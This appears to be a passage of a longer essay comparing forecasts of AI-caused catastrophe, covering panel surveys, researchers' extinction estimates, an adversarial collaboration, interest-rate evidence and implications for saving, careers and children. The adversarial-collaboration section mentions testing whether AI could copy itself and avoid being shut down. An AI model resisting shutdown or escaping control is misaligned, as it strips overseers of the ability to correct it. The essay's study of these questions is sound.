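The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 80% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose "rapid" anyway. The forecaster's best guess is

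0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

Another forecaster might be certain that progress will be middling and that about a quarter of the panel will still call it rapid. This person would also answer 24%, despite seeing no chance of rapid progress.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores forecasts. It penalises the square of each error, which rewards giving the average, 24%. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the first forecaster should answer 10%, the most likely share. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question and given a simple probability, and others probably did the same, so the 23% combines answers to different questions.

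The institute corrected its report, which now gives the figure as a predicted share of the panel. It chose the odd wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and check who predicted them well. Asking for the plain probability as well would have avoided the confusion.

The mistake affects the estimated risk of catastrophe less than one might expect. If we ignore the moderate scenario, the median expert's implied risk of catastrophe by 2100 is about 2.8% when the chance of rapid progress is 10%, 3.8% when it is 23%, and 6% when it is 50%. The mistake matters much more for predicting whether a particular job will exist in five years.

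### Individual estimates

People who work on AI safety often give far higher estimates than the panel. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable".

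Klainerman (2026) mentions two higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

These numbers are hard to compare directly because they cover very different periods. The table converts each one to an average yearly risk, assuming the risk is the same every year. The 2022 figures come from an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which Grace and colleagues cite.

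| Who | Estimate | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Median panel expert, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.14% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% chance of extinction within 10 years | Over 1% |
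| Jurkovic, 2025 | Over 50% chance that everyone is dead within 20 years | Over 3.4% |
| Williams, 2026 | 70% chance of extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 33% |

The highest estimate is several thousand times the lowest. Even the estimates from Hubinger and the panel's median expert differ by a factor of seven or more, although Hubinger's is for a worse disaster.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public should stop arguing about such numbers and ask where they come from. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, people who claim that AI could destroy the world are also advertising its power, and journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best.

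Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, which also depends on biology, politics and war. But Ball also mentions warnings from Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking that came years before today's AI companies were powerful, so the industry can't have invented the story. Advertising is also an unlikely motive for employees who resign and urge governments to restrain their former employer. Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but we can't judge from them whether it is true.

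### Whose record is better?

One way to choose between the groups is to compare their track records. The 2022 tournament included 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on them, and both underestimated AI progress. The results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, though they suggest that both groups may have expected powerful AI too late.

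Forecasters who are more worried about AI have done well recently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

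This supports their judgement about how fast AI improves. It is very little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and someone who predicts test scores very well can still be very bad at predicting what an AI would do with power.

### Where the disagreement lies

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why thoughtful people's estimates differ so much. It brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, and paid them to read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives their median answers at the end:

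| Question | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups were almost equally confident that very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected people to stay in charge for centuries after building machines that outperformed them at nearly everything, which is close to predicting an ordinary future. The worried experts expected that people would no longer be in charge by 2045.

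Eight weeks of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. The sceptics started at 0.10% and the worried experts at 25%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both sides looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to such a question would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

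The two groups started from different places. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very difficult. The worried experts started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the study replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably not strong enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. But the same kind of forecaster underestimated AI progress in the tournament, which weakens this reply.

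The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. Several incidents in 2026 look like the demonstrations they had in mind, so repeating the study now would be very informative.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what and 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values.

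The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems defending people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. Evidence could in principle settle this kind of disagreement, but some of it would become available only if the disaster happened.

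In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, one side pointed to reductions in loneliness, and the other replied that a relationship with a machine isn't the kind of good that matters. Values seemed to play a larger part here, although the sample was too small for Koçak and colleagues to be sure, and podcast guests aren't a random sample of any population. Judging whether a future is ordinary raises the same problem, because two people could agree on every fact about life in 2060 and still disagree about whether it was recognisable.

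### What interest rates imply

Surveys cost people nothing to answer, whereas investors lose money if they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. Their test starts from a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + growth × aversion to uneven consumption + yearly risk of death

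The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Lenders want a higher rate if they are impatient to spend or might not live to be repaid. They also want a higher rate if they expect to be much richer later, because an extra £100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. The aversion term measures how much less. If it is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra £100 half as much.

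With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1:

| What people expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3% |
| Growth of 2%, and a 3% risk each year that everyone dies | 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 | 6% |
| Growth of 10% and no such risk | 1 + 10 × 1 | 11% |

The clever part is that extinction and abundance both push interest rates up. If rates are low, investors expect neither.

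The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are real interest rates. The thirty-year bonds yielded about 2.5% in 2025, slightly below what the formula gives for ordinary growth and less than half of what it gives for either transformed future. The yield had risen from below zero at the end of 2021, but central banks fighting inflation and governments borrowing heavily are enough to explain the rise.

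So in 2025 investors as a whole did not share Jurkovic's expectations. If investors expected a 50% chance that everyone dies within 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to a 20-year interest rate. Hubinger's estimate would add about one point to a ten-year rate, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences on the rate. The panel's estimate of 5% by 2050 would add at most 0.2 points, which is too little to detect.

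The test is even worse at detecting a boom that investors consider possible but unlikely. Suppose they give a 20% chance to 10% growth for the next 30 years and an 80% chance to the usual 2%. The real yield on a 30-year bond would be about 3.7%, well below the 4.6% that average expected growth of 3.6% would suggest. The bond would be worth almost nothing in a boom, but most of its price comes from the other 80% of cases, where it would keep its full value. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformation is likely, but not that they have ruled it out.

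There are other objections:

- Investors may simply be wrong. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, nearly four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan.
- Someone who expects extinction can't easily profit from it. They can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money.
- The growth in the formula is growth in what lenders themselves consume. If most people expect AI to take their jobs, they will save more, and that pushes rates down.

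The last of these is the most serious, because one kind of transformation could leave interest rates low. If someone expected their own consumption to fall by 5% a year, the formula would give 1 − 5 = −4%, so they would be willing to save even if their savings shrank by 4% a year. If a few people owned the AI and everyone else feared becoming poorer, interest rates could be lower than they are today. The test works best for detecting whether markets expect a quick extinction or a widely shared boom, which are the two futures in Jurkovic's argument.

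### Saving, careers and children

A person can use the same reasoning to decide how much to save. Someone who would otherwise save a third of their income during 40 years of work, to pay for 20 years of retirement, should save less if they think there is only some chance that the savings will matter. But the amount falls more slowly than people might expect. With an aversion of 1:

| Chance that retirement savings will matter | Share of income to save |
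|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 59% | 23% |
| 25% | 11% |

The 59% figure is the chance of surviving five decades if each carries a 10% risk of extinction, which extends Hubinger's estimate much further than Hubinger did. The 25% figure is the probability left over if AI has a 60% chance of bringing death and a 15% chance of bringing a utopia where nobody needs a pension. Even with numbers this extreme, saving nothing would be a mistake.

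Savings would be more valuable in some futures, such as Hanson's, where people can no longer earn a living. This weakens the argument for spending now and is also a reason to prefer shares to a government bond that pays 2.5%.

When choosing a career, what matters most is how long the training takes to pay off. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each year there is a 5% chance that AI permanently takes over a profession. Someone who trains for ten years and hopes to work for 30 can expect only about nine years of work. Someone who trains for one year and hopes to work for 39 can expect about 16. Shorter training is better on this calculation, but not overwhelmingly, because both people lose most of the career they hoped for. Medicine might be safer than the calculation suggests if the law continues to require a human doctor. A student who would enjoy the training loses much less if the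 job disappears.

Children are harder to fit into this kind of calculation than pensions, because parents love a child long before it grows up, while a pension is worth nothing until retirement. If the risk of extinction were 10% per decade, the chance of avoiding it for 18 years would be about 83%. Parents have often faced worse odds, since roughly half of all children died before adulthood for most of history, though those parents had little choice about it. On Jurkovic's numbers, the chance of raising a child to adulthood is about even or worse, and reasonable people will disagree about whether that is a reason not to have one.

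Waiting for more information is also riskier when the decision is whether to have children. Someone who saves too little at 30 can save more at 40, and someone who picks the wrong career can retrain, but a couple who wait 15 years to see what AI does may no longer be able to conceive.

### Why expected value doesn't settle it

Pressing Jurkovic's button carries a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of utopia. If the utopia lasts a billion years, that 15% chance is worth 150 million years on average, compared with perhaps 60 more years of normal life. Jurkovic would still be very scared to press it.

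That fear is reasonable, because judging choices by expected years of life leads to absurd conclusions. By that measure, someone with 60 years left should press a button that gives them a one-in-10-million chance of living a billion years and otherwise kills them, since that chance is worth 100 years on average. Few people would press it, and it's hard to believe that everyone who refused would be making a mistake.

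One solution is to stop assuming that a life a million times longer is a million times better. Let dying now be worth 0, a normal life 1 and the utopia U, and suppose the remaining 25% is a normal life. Pressing the button is better than not pressing it if

0.15 × U + 0.25 > 1

which means that U must be greater than 5. So someone should press it only if they would value the utopia more than five times as much as the rest of their normal life. Some people would and others wouldn't, and no forecast can tell them which they are. A parent with young children might refuse whatever the value of U.

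Whoever presses the button risks only their own life, but a company that builds superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused. Most people don't get to decide whether superintelligence gets built. They can't change the 60% or the 15% by skipping a pension payment or putting off a child, so those choices should depend mainly on the futures in which they would make a difference. A pension matters if people grow old and still have bills to pay, but not if they are dead or living in a utopia.
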